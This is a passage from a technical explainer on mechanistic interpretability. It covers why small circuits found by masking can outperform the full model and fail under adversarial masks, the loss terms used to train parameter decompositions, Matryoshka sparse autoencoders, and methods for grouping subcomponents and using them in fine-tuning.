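The small circuit contains no query or key subcomponents, so under the causal-importance mask the last attention layer attends equally to "The", "princess" and "lost". This does no harm because the only remaining value subcomponent is at "princess", so nothing from the other two positions gets mixed in. The large circuit includes a key subcomponent at "princess" that belongs to the model's general mechanism for attending to the previous token, which the small circuit doesn't show.

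A search without an adversary also found six subcomponents for "his", again in two pathways. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. The removal experiment on the original model supports this better than this test does, because the small circuit for "his" isn't robust either.

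### How six components can beat the model

The six-component circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the whole model does because the loss rewards only a high probability for "her". An exact copy of the model would have a loss of $-\ln 0.586\approx0.53$, while the small circuit has a loss of 0.11. The search can get a lower loss than the model by leaving out components that support other words.

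A rough calculation shows how much may be missing from the circuit. Suppose each part of the network adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of "her", which are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$. The original model's log-odds are 0.35 and those of the six components alone are 2.14, so everything else contributes −1.79 in total. Under adversarial masks, the log-odds fall below −7.6. The other parts kept by these masks must therefore contribute −9.7 or less, and the parts removed at least +7.9.

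Real networks don't add up this neatly, but the example shows that a small total can hide large opposing effects. Some of the model outside the small circuit supports "her" and offsets the parts that favor other words. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise attribute the small circuit's failure to competing pathways that its six subcomponents don't suppress.

A circuit that outperforms the full model is therefore a warning sign, and other studies have found such circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that a circuit for matching verbs to their subjects had a median accuracy of 0.777, compared with 0.764 for the full model, and explains that ablation can remove distracting pathways outside the circuit. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 attention heads had a margin of 0.89 on one kind of prompt, compared with 0.55 for the full model. The paper calls this circuit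 complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But if the circuit does better alone, some of the omitted parts probably work against the right answer, and a full account of the model's prediction would include them.

The warning sign doesn't separate good circuits from bad ones by itself, since the 150-component circuit also beats the model when everything else is removed. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the option of minimizing the KL divergence from the original predictions at that position. This would at least stop rewarding excess confidence, but it would still miss omitted parts whose effects cancel out.

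A second sign is that every pathway in the circuit favors the chosen answer. The original model gave other words a combined probability of 0.414, so some part of the model must support them.

### Closing a bracket

The second case is the prompt "< u , v >", where the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "v". The search found 14 subcomponents without an adversary and 158 with one. The penalties were 0.1 and 0.05, so the two sizes are easier to compare than those for "her". The 14-component circuit predicts ">" under its own mask but fails completely under adversarial masks.

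To close the bracket, the model has to carry information from "<" to "v". In the large circuit, the second layer's attention carries some of this information, which helps trigger a query for an opening delimiter in the third layer. The two layers therefore work partly in series.

Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v". The large circuit has five of these. In the original model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. In the large circuit, it fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed near 1.000 under the causal-importance mask. Someone using only the causal-importance mask would have wrongly concluded that this layer's attention doesn't matter for the prediction. The 2022 completeness test also compares a circuit with the full model after removing the same parts from both.

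The close match between 0.021 and 0.015 is weaker evidence than it seems, because an adversary lowers the probability no matter what else is removed. A good control would be to remove something unimportant and check that the adversarial score barely changes. One candidate is to remove all but one of the fourth layer's attention output subcomponents, which lowers the original model's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498.

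The large circuit also led to a correct prediction about a new case. Its attention queries don't depend on the comma before "v", so Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the model would also predict ">" right after "u". The model's top prediction there was ">", with a probability of 0.119.

### Circuits found with learned masks

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the problem probably affects any method that searches for a circuit by masking without an adversary, which would include much of the literature. They point to Csordás and colleagues and De Cao and colleagues, who in 2021 learned masks over parts of a network and used those masks as the ablation. Conmy and colleagues later tested each part by replacing its activation. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turned the search into an optimization problem. *MechRL* (2026) states the usual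 standard of judging a circuit by what it can reconstruct alone.

Unlike in the princess case, the earlier studies by Csordás and colleagues and De Cao and colleagues fitted each mask to many inputs. This should help their circuits, because each mask had less freedom to exploit the details of one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it very unlikely that these circuits would survive adversarial masks, but did not test them. Their evidence comes from a few prompts on one small model.

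Independent evidence suggests that using many inputs is not enough. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) applies the pruning method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* to small two-layer language models. One task is to continue "when mia was at the park," with "she", or with "he" if the name is male, and a circuit of about 10 nodes is enough to do this. Drori then changed the targets to "when" for female names and "is" for male names, neither of which makes sense as a continuation. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with an accuracy above 95%.

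Other circuits gave the right answers but computed them differently from the original model. In one pronoun circuit, attention was uniform, although the original head attends strongly to the name. Uniform attention still works here, as in the princess circuit, because the remaining value nodes carry information only from the name.

Drori also pruned a model on prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", always with one male and one female name. The correct rule is to choose the pronoun that matches the first name's gender. Choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name gives the same answers on these prompts, but fails when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached low loss, and many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender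 prompts.

One cause may be the normalization before the output. With most nodes gone, the activations are smaller, so the normalization scales them up and a small contribution towards the right word becomes a large one. When Drori froze the scale at its original value, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. But they generalized better in one model and worse in another, so the scaling was not the only problem. In a comment on the post, a developer of parameter decomposition suggests that the search can also remove sets of important nodes whose effects cancel, and recommends letting an adversary choose which of the omitted nodes to put back.

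Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how often circuits found by standard methods pass a worst-case test. They used small vision networks, for which a verification program can prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance for every value the omitted parts can take over a continuous range of inputs. Of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, 33–63% passed, depending on the data set and the ablation.

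Certified circuits were also only slightly larger than ordinary ones. On one image data set, they averaged about 66 filters, compared with 64–65 for ordinary circuits, though finding one took about 90 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. In the bracket case, by contrast, the number of subcomponents rose from 14 to 158. This is probably because the omitted parts in the vision networks could only take values that occur together on some input, whereas the adversary of Bushnaq and colleagues mixes masks freely.

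Hadad and colleagues also show why the choice of test affects the search. They call a test *monotonic* if adding parts to a circuit that passes can never make it fail. Suppose a circuit has one part that carries the right answer and two others that cancel each other out. Removing either of those two alone breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps all three. With a monotonic test, the same search always ends with a circuit that would fail if any part or group of parts were removed. The test using the causal-importance mask is not monotonic, because the six-component circuit passes but fails when some of the omitted parts are restored.

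Many robustness checks, including agreement between random seeds, don't rule out a fault shared by all the circuits found, such as working only when the rest of the model is absent. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares its circuits with random sets of connections and repeats the search on three samples of data. The circuits clearly beat the random sets and overlap heavily from sample to sample, but they could still share such a fault. The same limit applies to *Certified Circuits* (2026), which guarantees robustness to changes in the data set used for the search.

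Some methods find missing parts without an adversary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts connections by how they combine. In an AND gate both inputs are necessary, in an OR gate either is enough, and in an ADDER gate their effects add up. Some searches that remove parts from the intact model miss OR gates, just as single removals miss the backup pair. Searches that restore parts to a damaged model can miss AND gates. Combining the two recovers more of the circuit, but it doesn't look for the most damaging mixture of partial removals.

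### Sufficient and complete accounts

One defense of the six-component circuit is that it answers a different question. A researcher may want to know which few subcomponents can produce "her" by themselves, and these six do. They also help the researcher find the model's main pathways quickly. They work on a related prompt too: on "The lady lost her crown", the same six at the same positions give "her" a probability of 0.895. Six subcomponents are much easier to study than 150, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all of the large circuit.

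This defense is sound unless someone also claims that the rest of the model is irrelevant. On the "lady" prompt, random masks are enough to lower the probability from 0.895 to 0.275. A sufficient circuit also may not be the only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits with little overlap both reproduce a model's performance on a task. In *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, a circuit found for one task reproduced the model's performance on a second task better than the circuit found for that second task did.

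The distinction matters most when someone wants to change the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026) used ten ways of ranking components to choose which to delete permanently. The rankings whose circuits scored higher on the usual faithfulness test tended to preserve less accuracy after deletion (rank correlation −0.78). This is one experiment, but it shows that a circuit can pass a sufficiency test and still be a poor guide to which components the model doesn't need.

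A complete account is harder to define, and its size depends on the standard used. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that raising faithfulness from 85–90% to nearly 100% required a much larger circuit. The 150-component circuit for "her" is also incomplete, as its adversarial score shows.

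The circuit may also include subcomponents that the prediction doesn't depend on. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, because the search would otherwise have removed them. But the search can keep a subcomponent because leaving it out would let the adversary exploit it, even if it has little effect on the original prediction. Removing each of the 150 from the original model, alone and in small groups, would help show which ones the prediction depends on.

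## Training a decomposition to pass the tests

To rule out false solutions during training, Bushnaq and colleagues minimize a sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal L=0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{rand}}+0.0002\,\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}+0.0001\,\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}+10^7\,\mathcal L_\Delta$$

The first two terms are the KL divergences under adversarial and random masks. The next two penalize high causal importances, and the last penalizes a large remainder component.

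| Term | Contribution at the last step | If too weak | If too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial masks | 0.29 | Some permitted masks wreck the output | Average accuracy suffers |
| Random masks | 0.12 | Training can stall early | Rare, damaging masks go unnoticed |
| Importance penalty | 0.22, with the frequency penalty | Too many subcomponents in use at once | Poor reconstruction |
| Frequency penalty | (included above) | Too few subcomponents, with several roles each | Same as for the importance penalty |
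| Remainder penalty | 24.0 | Subcomponents don't add up to the original weights | Training becomes harder |

The remainder penalty makes up almost all of the total loss, but it doesn't necessarily dominate training, because the optimizer uses each term's gradient rather than its size. The causal importances have no effect on this penalty, so it adds nothing to their gradients.

### The two reconstruction terms

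The reconstruction terms have a combined weight of 1, which Bushnaq and colleagues usually keep fixed while they tune the other terms. The random masks mainly keep training from stalling early on. They also prevent it from reducing typical accuracy to guard against the worst masks.

The adversarial term is harder to set up, because the search for damaging masks has to use little compute and still find them as the decomposition changes. The search's learning rate depends on the main learning rate and usually needs tuning. Deeper models may need more than three search updates per batch, with smaller steps.

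To see what the adversary contributes, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without it but with the same settings otherwise. They compared the cross-entropy loss of the two at different values of the source $r$, where a smaller $r$ leaves less of the unneeded part of the model. The decomposition trained with the adversary had a much lower loss when $r$ was small, a case that random masks rarely produce.

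The comparison probably overstates the adversary's benefit somewhat. Training with the adversary runs the masked network about four times per step instead of once, so the control run used less computation. If the random-mask term kept its coefficient of 0.5, the control run also had half the total weight on reconstruction, which made the same penalties on causal importance relatively stronger. A control with a random-mask coefficient of 1 and four draws per step would remove both differences.

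### The importance penalty

Let $n$ be the number of positions in a batch, and let $s_c$ be the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over those positions, where $g_c$ is the causal importance of subcomponent $c$. The two penalties are then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}=\frac1n\sum_c s_c,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{freq}}=\frac1n\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c).$$

If every score is 0 or 1, $s_c$ is the number of positions that need the subcomponent. The exponent $p$, which falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 during training, determines the penalty for scores between 0 and 1.

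| Score | Cost at $p=2$ | Cost at $p=1$ | Cost at $p=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

At first, the penalty on low scores is almost zero, so many subcomponents can stay partly in use while the optimizer finds their directions. The penalty's exponent falls below 1 at step 250,000 of 400,000, and by the end a score of 0.01 incurs 16% of the penalty on a score of 1, which pushes low scores to exactly zero. L0 therefore starts high and falls throughout training, and Bushnaq and colleagues find that the value of the penalty predicts the final L0 better than the early L0 does.

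An exponent above 1 would be a mistake in a sparse dictionary because it would reward splitting latents. If a latent with a value of 1 became ten identical latents with values of 0.1, the sum of squares would fall from 1 to 0.1. Splitting a subcomponent into ten equal parts instead raises the penalty about tenfold, because all ten parts must be at full strength to produce the output, so each gets a score of about 1. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as the likely reason why the 2025 stochastic method could use an exponent of 2 throughout training.

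The coefficient of the importance penalty is one of the hardest settings to get right. In the toy network with 100 features, setting it too high caused the partial splitting described earlier, and setting it too low left several subcomponents in use for a single feature. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend tuning this coefficient and leaving the schedule for $p$ unchanged.

### The frequency penalty rewards splitting

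The frequency penalty charges more per use for a subcomponent that many positions need. Suppose a batch has 1,000 positions and one subcomponent is needed at 500 of them. The penalty, before dividing by $n$, is

$$500\,\log_2 501\approx 4{,}484.$$

If two subcomponents share the work and each is needed at 250 positions, the total is

$$2\times250\,\log_2 251\approx 3{,}986.$$

Halving the number of uses lowers the logarithm by about 1, so the split reduces the frequency penalty by about 1 per use, or roughly 500 in total. More splitting reduces it further. With 500 subcomponents that are each needed once, the frequency penalty is only 500, so on its own it would favor a lookup table. The importance penalty is 500 in all three cases, so it doesn't prevent the split.

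Only the two reconstruction terms discourage splitting. With the published coefficients, the first split lowers the rest of the objective by about 0.00005, so it is favored if it raises both KL divergences by less than that. In the earlier plane example, suppose half of the 32,768 positions in a training batch need the two-dimensional mechanism. The correct decomposition uses two subcomponents at each of these positions and has a penalty of about 0.0016. Splitting the mechanism into eight pieces, with one needed at a time, lowers the penalty to about 0.00065. This split therefore lowers the total objective if interference between the pieces adds less than about 0.001 to the KL divergence, averaged over the whole batch.

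The frequency penalty is probably stronger than the importance penalty. At the last training step, the combined penalty was 1,102 per position before multiplication by 0.0002. The importance part can't be much larger than the L0, which was about 205, so roughly four fifths of the total came from the frequency part. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore advise lowering the importance coefficient when raising the frequency coefficient. Batch size also matters, because $s_c$ is a total over the batch. Doubling the batch adds about 1 to each logarithm, which increases the penalty for each use.

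### When a component should split

The purpose of the frequency penalty is to separate unrelated circuits that share one subcomponent. If circuits A and B write in the same direction $U$ but read different ones, their sum is still a single rank-one matrix:

$$UV_A^\top+UV_B^\top=U(V_A+V_B)^\top.$$

A theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition is an extreme example of this. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21, with only one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share their source or target neurons, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. Eight subcomponents can therefore replace 64, and the importance penalty is the same either way because only one subcomponent is in use at a time. If all circuits are equally common, giving each its own subcomponent makes each subcomponent active an eighth as often, which lowers the frequency penalty by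 about 3 per use.

This split is correct, and it passes the masking tests if the circuits don't interfere. While A is in use, B receives little or no input, so masking B changes almost nothing.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm mostly by trial and error, but also give a theoretical reason. Rounding errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more positions, so describing it accurately enough takes more bits. The number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses.

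### The remainder penalty

The remainder component can have a high rank, so it could hide a more complicated computation than any subcomponent could. The masks should in principle prevent this, because they treat the remainder as unneeded everywhere, but they are imperfect, so training also penalizes the average squared entry of $\Delta$. At the end of training this average was 0.0000024, or a typical entry of about 0.0015.

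Before the main training run, 400 steps with only this penalty bring the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest raising the penalty's coefficient by factors of ten until the error without masks or remainder is negligible. A higher value than necessary is mostly harmless, though an extremely high one can slow the rest of training.

### The scoring network

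The network that predicts the causal importances has about 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, compared with 67 million for the language model it scores. It takes the inputs to all 24 decomposed matrices, 27,648 numbers per position, and compresses them to 2,048. Eight transformer layers process the result, and a final linear map turns their output into 38,912 raw scores.

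Its attention covers later tokens as well as earlier ones, unlike the language model's. This makes sense because whether a subcomponent matters at one position may depend on whether a later token uses what it wrote there.

Such a powerful network would be a problem as the encoder of a sparse dictionary, since it might compute features that the model doesn't represent. Bushnaq and colleagues are less concerned about this for causal importances. A causal importance sets only the lowest value the mask can take, so the scoring network can't control how strongly an unneeded subcomponent acts, although it still determines which subcomponents must stay intact.

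The last step limits each raw score $z$ to the range from 0 to 1:

$$g=\min(1,\max(0,z)).$$

This function is flat below 0 and above 1, so its gradient there is zero. A subcomponent whose raw score fell below 0 would stay switched off, even if it turned out to be needed. The 2025 method avoided this by giving the function a slope of 0.01 below 0, which led to negative masks. Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that scaling an irrelevant subcomponent slightly below zero should be harmless, but negative masks turned out to make training unstable.

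The 2026 method sets negative scores to exactly 0 when it runs the network and changes only the gradient. For a negative raw score, it passes back 1% of the gradient from the reconstruction terms, and only when this would raise the score. This lets a needed subcomponent recover and keeps the raw scores of unneeded ones from drifting further and further below zero. Similarly, the penalties use a slope of 0.01 above 1, so they can still pull down a raw score that has climbed too high.

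### What to measure but not train on

The errors under the causal-importance mask and its rounded versions have to stay out of the training loss because they are easy to game.

The scoring network receives the inputs to the last layer's matrices, so it can largely infer what the original model will predict. If the mask equals the causal importance, a score of 0.37 multiplies a subcomponent by exactly 0.37. The scoring network could then produce the answer itself by setting the strengths of a few subcomponents that each promote certain words. Random masks remove this control because the same score allows any mask from 0.37 to 1. Rounding the masks removes the fine control over strength, but the scoring network can still choose which subcomponents to combine.

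Christensen and Smith train on the causal-importance mask but combine it with random masks, which limits the cheating. Their low error under the causal-importance mask is still weaker evidence than it would be if they had used that mask only for testing.

A decomposition can also be trained to match hidden activations. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a version with an extra term for this, which lowered the mean squared error under random masks from 0.41 to 0.33. They leave the term out of their main method because a perfect match would also reproduce noise from superposition that has no effect on the output.

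They recommend the following checks, starting with the most important:

1. The adversarial error, with fresh sources that are the same for all texts in the batch.
2. L0, which should be well below the ranks of the original matrices.
3. The error under random masks, for typical performance.
4. The error with everything unmasked except the remainder, which is removed.
5. The errors under the causal-importance mask and rounded masks.

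The 2025 paper adds a check with a known answer. Researchers can insert an identity matrix into a language model and see whether the method recovers it as a single high-rank component. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect at least some causal importances to equal 1 on most inputs. If none do, the importance penalty is probably too strong.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect the importance coefficient and the two learning rates to need the most tuning for a new model. Tuning them by watching the adversarial error can also overfit to one version of the test, so the final test should use different texts and a longer search.

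### Results on toy models and small transformers

The 2025 stochastic method had no adversarial or frequency term, but it worked well on toy models whose mechanisms are known. Bushnaq and colleagues found that in both the 5-feature and the 40-feature network from earlier, with or without the identity matrix, each column of the first weight matrix had a subcomponent pointing in the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000. The subcomponents were also within about 3% of the right length, while those from Braun and colleagues' earlier method were about 10% too short.

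The older method penalized its components' weights directly to keep the components simple, which also shrank them. The stochastic method penalizes only the causal importances. If a subcomponent's causal importance falls to 0.95, the mask may remove up to 5% of it, but the subcomponent keeps its full length.

The toy network with 100 features is harder because it has only 50 neurons to compute $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each feature. The stochastic method split the first MLP matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per feature, and each used the same neurons as the original network. It treated the second matrix as one mechanism of rank 50. Braun and colleagues had found 100 components there. Bushnaq and colleagues now consider that result a mistake, caused by a poor guess at how many components to keep.

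The method also worked on versions of this network with the neurons spread over two or three layers, while the older method had difficulty with more than two layers. But the results depended on the random seed, and in the two-layer network the subcomponents had slightly too large an effect, for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues did not understand.

Christensen and Smith extended the method to small transformers later in 2025. Their toy transformer has to repeat the token that followed an earlier copy of the last token. The model first adds information about the earlier copy to the token after it, then matches that information to the last token to find which token to repeat. The decomposition needed only one query and one key subcomponent in each layer, and one value subcomponent in the first. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five in use at a time, probably because it has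 to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

The first key subcomponent appears to match each token with the next position. When Christensen and Smith removed the position information from the query, attention to the preceding token fell from 1.0 to 0.094, which supports this reading.

In the experiment on GPT-2 small, doing the most damage to the prediction that Kobe Bryant plays basketball required suppressing one direction at his first name and another at his last name. For Tiger Woods, suppressing one direction at the last name was enough. A simple search for where a fact is located might miss this result. Both edits affected the first MLP layer. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit removed the link from the athlete to the sport but not the link from the sport to the athlete.

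Tests on these small models did not show how badly random masks can miss the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues report that random masks alone were enough in many toy settings and that the problems appeared when they tried the method on language models.

### Training sparse dictionaries in similar ways

Masking a dictionary's inactive latents changes nothing, but training can still include tests that resemble masking. One such test inserts the dictionary's reconstruction into the model and compares the final predictions with the original model's. This amounts to a fixed mask that removes the reconstruction error. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) replaces the usual reconstruction loss with the KL divergence between these predictions. The usual loss wastes latents because it rewards capturing large features even if the model barely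 uses them.

But a model can give the right output through the wrong computation, as the transcoders trained on final predictions showed when they failed under a different replacement protocol. The 2024 paper also includes a variant that has to reproduce the activations in all later layers. This requirement rules out solutions that change the later computation and still give the right output, but the dictionary may again use latents to represent activations that don't matter.

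Another option is to remove part of the dictionary during training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first $m$ of them to reconstruct the activation $x$ for several values of $m$:

$$\sum_{m}\Big\lVert x-\Big(\sum_{i\le m}z_i\,d_i+b\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its write vector and $b$ is a constant. Each term masks every latent after the first $m$, whether or not it is active. The toy experiment drew ten random cutoffs $m$ per batch. The main experiment used five fixed cutoffs, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, because they scored slightly better.

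This discourages absorption. In the earlier example with a parent direction $w_1$ and a child direction $w_2$, suppose both features are present and the cutoff keeps only the parent's latent. If the parent's latent is active, the reconstruction is $w_1$ and the squared error is 1. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent's role, the parent's latent is inactive, so the reconstruction is zero and the squared error is 2. The encoder runs only once for all cutoffs, so the parent's latent can't be active for the short dictionary and inactive for the full one.

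On Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary. Detecting a word's first letter took one latent instead of three. But explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues found that most scores stayed the same or improved as they enlarged the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the scores of other designs often got worse.

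The protection against absorption depends on the order of the latents. Fixed cutoffs keep or remove all the latents in a block together, so they don't discourage absorption inside a block. The last block contains 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary. Random cutoffs can separate any two latents, but they help only if the more general latent comes first.

*HiPACE* (2026) questions whether training reliably puts the parent feature first. If the shortest dictionary has a single latent, the best direction for that latent may be a mixture of the parent and its children, because the average activation is such a mixture. The usual explanation of why Matryoshka training works therefore needs an extra assumption about the data or the optimizer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that the method doesn't fully solve the problems of sparse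 dictionaries.

Matryoshka training also sets a weaker requirement than parameter decomposition does. A shortened dictionary only has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can, whereas removing unneeded subcomponents should leave the output unchanged. Matryoshka training makes the latents more complete, but it does not test how the network computed the activation.

### Grouping subcomponents into mechanisms

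To group subcomponents into full components after training, Bushnaq and colleagues start with every subcomponent in its own group and merge groups to lower the cost

$$\sum_i s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ the number of positions that need group $i$, and $r_i$ its number of subcomponents. The first part is the cost of naming the groups in use, and the second is the cost of describing their contents. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance. Suppose there are 10,000 groups and two equally common subcomponents. If each is needed at 90% of the positions where the other is, merging them pays off for any $\alpha$ below about 60. At 50%, $\alpha$ has to be below about 6.6.

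In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner (Goodfire) compared ten ways to group subcomponents. Mayner had predicted that the Fisher cosine would do best. This gradient-based method groups subcomponents if small changes to them would affect the output in similar ways. The test used 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms and scored the groups so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

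The prediction was wrong. Grouping subcomponents by how often they are important together scored 0.99, while the Fisher cosine scored −0.01. When Mayner first rounded the causal importances to 0 or 1, the score fell to 0.98 with a threshold of 0.1 and to 0.76 with a threshold of 0.01, the default that Bushnaq and colleagues use. Very low causal importances may therefore cause errors in their groups.

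However, grouping by shared importance works only when the importance scores are informative. On 27 artificial decompositions where the causal importances carried no signal, it did no better than chance, while the Fisher cosine scored 0.36. In the main test, every method also received the correct number of groups, which nobody knows for a real model.

The mechanisms of the 67-million-parameter language model are unknown, so Mayner compared how well a limited number of groups preserved its predictions. Shared importance again did better than the gradient-based methods. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the groups it selected lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with less than 2 for two gradient-based methods. Keeping only those groups restored almost all of the original prediction. But removing them also harmed predictions on unrelated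 text more, so part of the difference may arise because shared importance selects groups that matter more in general.

### Using the decomposition in fine-tuning

Subcomponents can also be used to fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. In a 2026 experiment, one of the method's developers adjusted only the strengths of selected subcomponents to try to destroy the language model's ability to predict German without harming its English. The developer compared this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that adds small trainable matrices to the model.

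The first attempt adjusted 16 subcomponents and often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well as its German. This may be because most of the subcomponents had automatically generated labels that described foreign-language text in general. Only one label mentioned German alone. Adjusting just that subcomponent raised the German loss to the level of uniform guessing and raised the English loss by less than 0.1. This took only 4 tokens of German training text, compared with 32 for LoRA. It also left French and Spanish almost unchanged, although the training objective protected only English. LoRA damaged both French and Spanish, even when restricted to the same weight matrix.

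Performance on Italian still got worse, and on closer inspection the subcomponent didn't seem to be purely German. The comparison of 4 tokens with 32 also makes the method look better than it is, because training and labeling the decomposition had already used far more German text. Nobody has tested whether a sparse dictionary would do as well.

The best solution reversed the sign of the subcomponent. Masks only range from 0 to 1, so no masking test had checked whether reversing the sign would be safe for other text. An optimizer that fine-tunes the strengths could keep them within this tested range, but the edit would be weaker.

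The decomposition could also help researchers study what ordinary fine-tuning changes. Bushnaq and colleagues propose expressing each training update as existing subcomponents growing, shrinking or changing direction, plus a remainder that these changes don't account for. They also suggest decomposing only the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Researchers could then use the masks to test which parts of that difference matter on a given input.
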